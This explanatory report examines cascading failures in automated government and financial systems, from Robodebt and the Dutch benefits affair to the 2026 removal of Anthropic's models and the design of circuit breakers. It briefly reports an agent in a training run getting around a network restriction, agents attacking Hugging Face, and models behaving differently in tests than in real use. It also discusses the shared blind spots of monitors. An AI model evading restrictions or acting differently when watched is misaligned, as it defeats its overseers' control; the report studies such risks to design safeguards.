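Software played a smaller part in the Dutch case than in Australia. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model that learned from earlier cases and selected applications for closer inspection. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax authority had used applicants' nationality unlawfully, including in this model. A member of staff inspected each selected file. But according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model gave no reason for a high score, so the inspector knew only that it had flagged the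 applicant as suspicious.

The tax authority kept a list of possible fraudsters, many of whom had done nothing wrong, and shared information from it with other public bodies. It also marked some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan. As a result, they lost wages or savings to debts they might have paid off slowly.

The courts mostly failed to correct the error. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, accepted for years that the law required full repayment, and lower courts followed it. In October 2019 it changed its interpretation and allowed the authority to take account of a parent's circumstances. In 2021 it acknowledged that it had kept the strict interpretation for too long. The national ombudsman had already called in 2017 for compensation for 232 families whose payments the authority had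 stopped. Most of the pressure for a wider correction came from parents and their lawyers, two members of parliament and journalists.

*Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report, was published in December 2020, and the government resigned four weeks later. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next government. Nearly 70,000 parents applied for compensation, and officials recognised about 40,000 of them as victims. They were still handling compensation in 2025. The affair clearly damaged affected families' trust in the state, but its effect on trust across the whole population is hard to separate from that of the pandemic, which began in the same period.

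Neither case involved AI systems that interacted with each other. Robodebt used a fixed calculation, and much of the Dutch harm came from a harsh rule that people applied. The two cases show that institutions can pass on an automated error and fail to correct it, but they are not evidence of how often AI agents would make such errors.

### When a supplier disappears

A public body can also lose access to a system that works correctly. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. The order followed a dispute over military uses of Claude, in which Anthropic had refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called the company a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to end all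 business with it.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the General Services Administration, which runs a shared AI platform for the government, suspended Anthropic's models the day the directive was issued. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and within a week the Treasury, Veterans Affairs and others had done the same. The event was a common shock in that every agency received the same directive.

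The courts have since ruled differently under two statutes. Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in one of the two statutes Hegseth had used. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the other statute by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this statute covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product, and that the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks can count as manipulation even without a bad motive. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To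 Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing.

The known effects on agencies' work were small and uneven. The Treasury told FedScoop that its engineers had moved easily to tools from OpenAI and Google. The Office of Personnel Management said that it had barely begun to use Claude and expected no effect on its functions. The State Department could replace Claude within days because it had designed its chatbot to run on several models. But the replacement was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than Claude's, according to Defense One (2026). A diplomat who asked about an election held in early 2025 might get an outdated answer from a chatbot that appeared to work as before.

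The Department of Health and Human Services switched Claude off before asking its divisions to find out which systems depended on it. The agency in charge of nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. Outside government, more than a hundred companies contacted Anthropic with concerns, and associations of government contractors told the court that the measures had badly disrupted their members' work. The contractors had an interest in the case, and their associations gave no count of delayed or failed public services.

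The Pentagon depended on Claude more heavily and took longer to leave. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, expected little disruption (MeriTalk, *DOD CTO predicts minimal disruption in Anthropic exit*). But people inside the department told Air Force Times that some staff were delaying the switch because they had built automated workflows on Claude (*Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude*, 2026). Developers would also lose AI agents they had built to search large amounts of data. The deadline for removing the software moved from 27 August to 2 September and then to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense (2026). A chatbot that answers questions is easy to replace because the user notices little beyond a different style, but replacing an agent means rebuilding and testing its instructions, permissions and links to other software.

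The heaviest users had a long phase-out in that withdrawal, but some customers had no such notice when they lost access to models in June. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the US government had ordered it to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer at once. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), and access returned from 1 July, about 18 days after it had ended.

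No public service is known to have failed because of this suspension. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and customers could switch to them without a new contract. The suspended models were also newly launched, so few public bodies can have built much on them. The episode still matters to governments outside the United States, because a decision by the American government can cut off their access overnight, even if they have a valid contract and the supplier meets all its obligations.

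A supplier may also withdraw one capability and leave the rest of the service running. In September 2026, after an agent in a training run got around a network restriction, OpenAI announced that it would pause training, testing and running its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press reported this mainly as a pause in training, and no public body is known to have lost a service. If a supplier applied such a pause to its customers, a chatbot that summarises documents could continue, but an agent that looks up records or files decisions would stop.

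The order against Anthropic also made the remaining suppliers more important. Reuters' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026) reports that the State Department, the Treasury and Health and Human Services directed staff to rivals such as OpenAI and Google when they left Claude. If four suppliers each served a quarter of all agencies and one withdrew, splitting its agencies evenly among the other three would leave each with a third. The next withdrawal would then force a third of all agencies to switch, some of them for the second time.

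### Do slow adoption and human judgement break the chain?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that new AI methods affect society slowly, as electricity did, because organisations have to change jobs, rules and habits before they can use them. They write that adoption lags decades behind invention where mistakes are serious. Applied to public bodies, their argument suggests that an official, a lawyer or a judge would usually review an AI system's mistaken output before the error could spread from one institution to the next.

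The withdrawals of 2026 support the claim about adoption. Agencies could do without Claude because most of them used it for drafts, code and trials. If it had been deciding claims, switching it off in an afternoon would have stopped payments or forced staff to decide thousands of cases by hand. The withdrawals are weaker evidence about the future, because reported uses of AI nearly doubled in a year. Much also depends on whether agencies move from chatbots to agents, which the inventories do not show clearly.

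Slow adoption offers less protection against simple automation. Robodebt needed no advanced AI and went from a pilot in 2015 to about 20,000 letters a week the following year. The government wanted the savings it promised, which came from removing the staff who used to check each case. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this was a reckless use of old technology and is weak evidence of how agencies will adopt new models. But the same pressure to save money will apply to AI agents, which can take over more of the checking.

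Human discretion gave mixed results. In the Netherlands, people were involved at every stage, but the inspector had no explanation of the score and the judge thought the law left no choice. Carney examined the calculation behind a debt and stopped the error in the cases before him, but he had no power to stop the scheme. A human check seems to have worked only when the person could see the evidence behind the automated result and was free to reject it. It ended the error for everyone only when the decision also bound the agency in other cases.

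The speed of legal review depended heavily on who was harmed. Anthropic obtained a court order 27 days after the president's announcement. It had lawyers ready, and it told the court it could lose billions of dollars in revenue. A typical Robodebt demand was for a few thousand dollars, too little to justify the cost of a Federal Court case, and the agency could end an individual case by cancelling the debt. An AI error shared across benefits systems would probably resemble Robodebt, with many small losses and few people able to sue.

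Staff also learn what to check over time, and after months with a model they know where it tends to go wrong. A researcher who studies excessive trust in machines told Scientific American that after a forced switch, staff may look for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones. When many agencies switch in the same week, as they did in March 2026, human checks are weakest at all of them at the same time.

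## Which safeguards limit cascades and unintended coordination?

Each safeguard acts on a particular mechanism, so none works against every failure described so far. A barrier between two groups of agents can stop a false fraud flag from spreading from one to the other, but it doesn't protect them if both install the same bad update.

| Safeguards | Mechanism they act on | What they leave untouched |
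|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, narrow permissions, rate limits | A fault that passes from agent to agent | A bad update that reaches every segment at once |
| Different models, staged updates, manual fallback | Failure of a shared component | False messages that persuade any model |
| Circuit breakers | A feedback loop that runs away | The pressure behind the loop, such as shares still waiting for a buyer |
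| Agent identity, fees, filing limits | More work than staff can handle | Bad decisions that give people good reason to appeal |
| Group tests, contact records, outside investigation | Joint behaviour that nobody notices | Harm that is complete before anyone looks |

Most of the evidence comes from finance and ordinary software, since few organisations have tried these measures on large groups of AI agents.

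### Containing spread

Segmentation confines an outbreak to one segment if the fault starts in only one and neither messages nor technical links cross the boundary. Narrow permissions limit what a faulty agent can do inside its segment. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (draft, June 2026) recommends giving agents and their sub-agents only the access they need for a task. Narrow permissions protect less when agents pool what they find, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

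A rate limit caps how many messages or requests an agent can send in a given time. Suppose a faulty agent sends m messages an hour, each to a different agent, and each causes a further fault with probability p. If staff stop the agent after D hours, its branching ratio is

β = m × p × D.

If an agent sends 60 messages an hour, one in 200 succeeds, and someone steps in after four hours, β is 1.2. Capping the agent at 40 messages an hour lowers β to 0.8, as does stopping it after 2 hours and 40 minutes. If nobody ever stops the agent, the cap only delays the outbreak.

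An hourly cap on each agent's messages can block legitimate work on the first of the month, when an agent may need to send 100 messages an hour. An operator can also evade the cap by splitting the work among several agents, so a limit works best when it applies to the person or company running them.

Access controls can become a shared weakness too. The Financial Stability Board describes systems that grant and withdraw permissions in real time, depending on how a user or agent behaves. If an agency routes all its agents through one such system, and that system starts to return wrong answers, it could lock them all out at once, much as Amazon's support site locked out legitimate customers in 2025.

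### Preparing for a shared failure

Staged updates limit the damage from a bad release but delay good ones. Suppose an agency updates 1 per cent of its 10,000 computers on the first day, raises the total to 10 per cent on the second and updates the rest on the third. If the update closes a security hole, 9,900 machines stay exposed on the first day and 9,000 on the second. The Financial Stability Board expects this delay to become more dangerous because advanced AI finds and exploits such holes faster. When a fix has to wait, the Board suggests using defences outside the program to block known attacks. Staging also misses faults that appear only at particular times, such as during the month-end payment run, or under other special conditions.

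A manual fallback works only if it has enough capacity. Suppose an agency decides 2,000 claims a day with AI, and 40 trained staff could each decide ten a day by hand. A five-day outage leaves 8,000 claims undecided. If the AI system can handle 200 extra claims a day afterwards, clearing the backlog takes 40 working days. But if only 300 of each day's claims are urgent, the staff can decide them all on time. The agency therefore needs a way to identify urgent claims without the AI system.

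Rehearsals show whether staff still know the rules and can reach the files. A British group of financial firms and authorities keeps a library of crisis scenarios for these rehearsals. Its 2026 edition was the first to include AI, according to the Financial Stability Board. In one scenario, an attacker uses AI agents to get past a firm's controls and create staff accounts for theft and fraud. That scenario tests how a firm handles an attack, but not how it copes with many lawful agents acting alike.

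Some banks doubt that they could shut down a faulty model in an orderly way. Stephen T, an individual respondent to the board's consultation, cites a survey of 230 American banking professionals by the software and information company Wolters Kluwer. About 34 per cent named procedures for shutting down a model as the AI-related area where their institution was least prepared. The answers were the respondents' own impressions, not results from testing the banks.

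The Bank of England is considering a fallback called "enhanced recovery", which would let one bank take over another's basic functions during a disruption, according to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*. This would help little if both banks had lost the same AI supplier.

### What trading halts did

The best-studied circuit breakers are rules that halt a whole stock market after a large fall. Under the American rules as revised in 2012, trading stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index is down 7 per cent and again at 13 per cent, unless it is 3.25 p.m. or later. At 20 per cent, trading stops for the day. MIT Sloan reports that the American breaker was triggered only once before the pandemic, on 27 October 1997, and then four times in ten days at the pandemic's start. The halts did not end the fall, since the index reached its lowest point on 23 March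 2020, after the last of them, but we cannot know how far it would have fallen without them.

China introduced its own circuit breaker in January 2016, with a 15-minute halt at 5 per cent and closure for the day at 7 per cent. The market hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January. It lost more than 10 per cent in four trading days, and the authorities then suspended the rule. Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) argues that a 5 per cent limit may have been too low for such a volatile market. The two limits were also close together, so after the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points was enough to close the market.

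A trading halt can also cause the selling it is supposed to interrupt. Economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose a trader needs cash today, the market is down 4.5 per cent, and trading stops at 5 per cent. Selling immediately costs an extra 0.5 per cent because buyers are scarce, while being unable to sell would cost 3 per cent. The trader should therefore sell now if the chance of a halt is above one in six. Each such sale pushes the price closer to the limit, which gives other traders the same reason to sell.

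*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a market where trading halts if prices reach a limit. In the model, as prices approach the limit, volatility rises sharply, trading surges, and a halt becomes more likely. The paper's data supported these predictions. The model also shows that a circuit breaker can leave investors as a whole better or worse off.

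Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) concluded that the Chinese halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and added to volatility. Researchers disagree about whether a magnet effect occurred during those days, and some intraday data show none. VoxChina's *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* cites related evidence from limits on how far a single share's price may move in a day. Earlier studies found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit and, more weakly, towards the lower one.

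Halting trading in only part of a market can shift instability to the rest. *Intraday Rallies and Crashes* (2016) found that when trading in one share stops, traders' strategies spread heavy trading and volatility to related shares that remain open. In 2010, the E-mini market recovered after a five-second pause, but the pause did not protect many individual shares, which were still trading and fell further.

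Hui Chen, one of the economists who developed the model, told MIT Sloan that regulators had designed circuit breakers "based largely on intuition and trial and error". Those designs therefore offer little to copy directly for AI agents.

### Would AI trading need its own halt?

In June 2026, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England asked whether markets need circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading everywhere "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown" (The Business Times, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*). Existing trading halts respond to any large fall, whatever its cause, so a rule for AI failures would add something only if it acted earlier or stopped only AI traders.

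Halting only AI traders could make a fall worse if they are also the main buyers. In the 1987 example, with automatic sales at 0.84 and buying at 0.5, a 1 per cent shock grew into a 1.5 per cent fall. Suppose AI agents make a quarter of those sales and four-fifths of those purchases. Halting them would cut automatic sales to 0.63 and buying to 0.1, and the same shock would grow into a 2.1 per cent fall. A regulator would need to know these shares before halting AI traders, but trading records do not reliably show which orders come from AI.

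A public agency could use a circuit breaker too. The benefits agency described earlier decides about 2,000 claims each working day and normally refuses 200. If claims vary only by chance, the daily number of refusals has a standard deviation of about 13, so a rule that stops automatic refusals after the 300th in a day would almost never trigger by accident. When the faulty update doubled refusals, this rule would have caught the problem on the first day instead of after ten weeks. Staff would then have to decide the held cases, and a recession or a new law could also trigger the rule by raising the number of refusals. The rule would miss an error that changed which claims were refused without increasing the total.

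A public limit on incoming claims would create its own magnet effect. If the agency announced that it would close its website each day after 10,000 claims, every claimant's agent would have a reason to file just after midnight.

### Limiting filings without shutting people out

Filing fees deter people whose expected award is less than the fee, whether or not they are right. Suppose filing costs €50. A worker who is owed €55 and has an 80 per cent chance of winning has an expected award of €44, so she does not file. Another worker, with a 1 per cent chance of winning €20,000, has an expected award of €200, so he files. This helps explain why fees at British employment tribunals did not raise the share of claims that succeeded. Refunding the fee to winners would make it worthwhile for the first worker to file, if she has €50 to spare, but would not deter the second.

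A limit on filings per person is easier on people with small claims. If 950 people file once each and 50 people file 40 times each, the agency receives 2,950 claims. With a limit of three per person, it receives 1,100. But the limit also blocks anyone with a fourth genuine grievance, such as a tenant whose landlord keeps breaking the law. If the agency allowed exceptions for such cases, someone would have to read each request.

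These limits work only if the agency knows whom each agent represents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes identifiers for agents and ways to tie an agent's actions to a person or company answerable for them. A bank could then check that a customer had authorised a particular agent instead of inferring this from a password. An identifier does not show whether a claim has merit, and strict identity checks would exclude some people without papers or a smartphone. A charity that files for hundreds of clients would look like a single heavy user unless the system recorded each client separately.

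### Seeing what a group of agents does

An operator can look for unintended coordination by running agents together before release. The Financial Stability Board recommends that firms test how their agents interact with other agents before and after deployment, and limit the agents' outside contacts until the firm is confident that the agents can handle them safely.

Group tests, however, are better at finding common problems than at proving that a population of agents is safe. Testing every combination is impossible. Fifty agent products form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and each update changes some of them. Tests can also easily miss rare failures. After 300 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be close to 1 per cent, which is up to 100 failures a day at 10,000 interactions a day. Breeden also pointed to evidence that some models behave differently in tests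 than in real use.

Records of agents' contacts with each other help investigators after a failure. The Financial Stability Board suggests that firms record the tools and data an agent used, its reasoning at each decision and the outcome. Recording which other agents' output it relied on would also help investigators tell whether a failure spread between agents or had a common cause. One drawback is the risk to privacy, because a full record of the work of agents that handle benefit claims would put claimants' medical and financial details in another place that someone could break into.

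Automated monitors that run on the same model can all miss the same faults. Nagaraj and Lee derive the general result that adding monitors cannot remove a blind spot they all share.

Outside investigators also need records from more than one organisation. After the 2010 Flash Crash, American regulators could combine trading data from many firms. The outside review of the Hugging Face attack was less independent, since OpenAI controlled access to its own records and set the review's scope. If agents from an agency, a bank and a claims firm had been involved, an investigator might have needed to negotiate with each. A public body with the power to demand such records could avoid this, but companies would want their trade secrets protected.

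### Why detection may come too late

Nagaraj and Lee argue that only prevention can lower the risk of irreversible harm, and that detecting a problem and reversing its effects cannot lower it at all. By prevention, they mean changes made beforehand, such as removing an agent's ability to take a dangerous action or reducing dependence on one model.

The argument rests on the premise that review cannot stop an irreversible action. Suppose agents take such an action at an average rate of h per day. The chance of at least one within T days is

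1 − e^(−hT).

Monitoring that can neither stop the action nor make it rarer does not change the risk in this formula, so a careful operator faces the same risk as a careless one. At a rate of one such action per 1,000 days, each has a 31 per cent chance of at least one in a year. Taking the dangerous permission away from half the agents would halve h and lower the chance to 17 per cent.

Nagaraj and Lee state the result as conditional on this premise, so it weakens wherever review sometimes succeeds. If review stops a share r of the actions, the rate falls to (1 − r)h:

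| Share of irreversible actions that review stops | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Half | 17% |
| Nine in ten | 3.6% |

Stopping half of the actions by review is therefore as useful as removing half of them beforehand. The theorem is convincing for a cryptocurrency transfer that settles in seconds. It fits an eviction less well, because the law usually requires a notice period, which a caseworker could use to find a mistake. The premise also holds for an eviction if automation removes that delay or nobody uses it to check for mistakes.

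An operator can sometimes gain time to stop a harmful action by adding a delay, such as a 24-hour hold on large payments, or by requiring human approval. Approving every action would be expensive. If agents take 50,000 actions a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, the operator needs about 52 people working eight hours. If only 500 of those actions are irreversible and the operator reviews only those, about five people could spend five minutes on each.

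Nagaraj and Lee give two more reasons to prefer prevention. Attackers who face good monitoring may shift to the irreversible actions that monitoring cannot stop. Detectors also have to keep improving as attackers' AI improves, whereas even the best attacker cannot use an ability that an agent no longer has. However, removing an ability also prevents the agent from using it for legitimate work. Detection is still valuable for harm that people can undo, and it can show which abilities to remove.

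### When one safeguard weakens another

Using a variety of models may mean using worse ones. Suppose an agency decides 2,000 claims a week. Its best model gets 5 per cent wrong and its second choice 8 per cent. Splitting the work evenly raises the number of errors from 5,200 to 6,760 a year. But an update that ruins every decision of one model for a week then affects 1,000 claims instead of 2,000. That benefit justifies 1,560 extra errors a year only if the agency and the tribunal could cope with 1,000 ruined decisions but not 2,000. The agency could also keep the second model tested and ready without using it for everyday decisions. This costs money but doesn't add errors, at least until every other agency switches to the same standby and overloads it.

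Isolation has a similar drawback. In the queue model, two caseworkers with separate queues at 95 per cent load have an average of 19 open cases each, or 38 together. If they share one queue, the total falls to about 19, because neither sits idle while the other has cases waiting. Separating the queues to stop errors from spreading would therefore roughly double the number of open cases. A compromise is to transfer unfinished cases with their original evidence but without scores or conclusions, so that the second office shares the work without inheriting the first one's mistakes.

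Common standards make agents easier to identify, test and stop, but a flaw in the standard affects everyone who uses it. Identical settings can cause problems even when they are sensible for each user individually, as with the data centres in Virginia that all disconnected after three voltage dips. Regulators could let firms build the required protection in different ways, or give them different trigger points so that they do not all stop at once, but this variation would make compliance harder to check.

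### What rules exist

The Financial Stability Board published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. For higher-risk uses, it calls more intensive human oversight critical and says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The board also dropped its June suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and now warns that agents do not reason like humans. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that new tools or prompts can change an agent's actions and capabilities. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) describes oversight that intensifies as an agent's autonomy, complexity and risk increase.

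The guidance is not binding. The Financial Stability Board called its draft a "menu" of practices and said it did not intend to set an international standard. The GFMA (2026), which represents large financial firms, asked the board to keep to broad principles and not let its practices and examples become prescriptive rules. Its members have an interest in this because they would have to pay for compliance, but detailed rules for such new technology could soon be out of date. According to Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*, supervisors may come to use the practices to judge whether firms are meeting their existing duties.

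Binding rules cover some of the shared suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, lets European supervisors designate technology suppliers as critical, inspect them and issue recommendations. The first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no specialist AI laboratory. Britain has had a similar regime since January 2025, but it applies to a supplier only after the Treasury designates it. A parliamentary committee complained in January 2026 that the Treasury had not yet designated any. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that the committee said the regulators' "wait-and-see approach" exposed the public to potentially serious harm.

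Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those that pose "systemic risk", to evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks across the EU, protect the models against attackers, and report serious incidents. These duties apply to each provider and its own model, so they could reveal that one model is easy to manipulate, but not necessarily that two well-behaved models from different providers block each other.

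The measures that most directly address interaction between AI systems are still proposals. Besides identifiers, Chan and colleagues suggest separate channels for agents' traffic, which an operator could close without cutting off human users, and ways to reverse an agent's actions. Breeden has raised the possibility of a market-wide halt for AI trading, but it is not a planned rule.

None of these rules requires firms to test their agents together with other firms' agents. The Financial Stability Board recommends interaction tests but does not oblige competitors to supply agents for them. The EU's financial rules allow several firms to jointly test the security of a shared supplier. Such a test could expose a weakness the firms have in common, but not how their agents respond to one another.

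Firms are unlikely to fill this gap voluntarily. Nagaraj and Lee show in a model that firms linked by contagion spend too little on prevention, because each pays the full cost while much of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a joint test costs €1 million and prevents €5 million of expected damage, spread evenly across ten firms. No firm would pay for the test alone, since each would gain only €500,000. The ten could split the cost at €100,000 each, but each firm would do better to let the others pay. A regulator could solve this by making all ten contribute, if it had authority over every firm whose agents took part.
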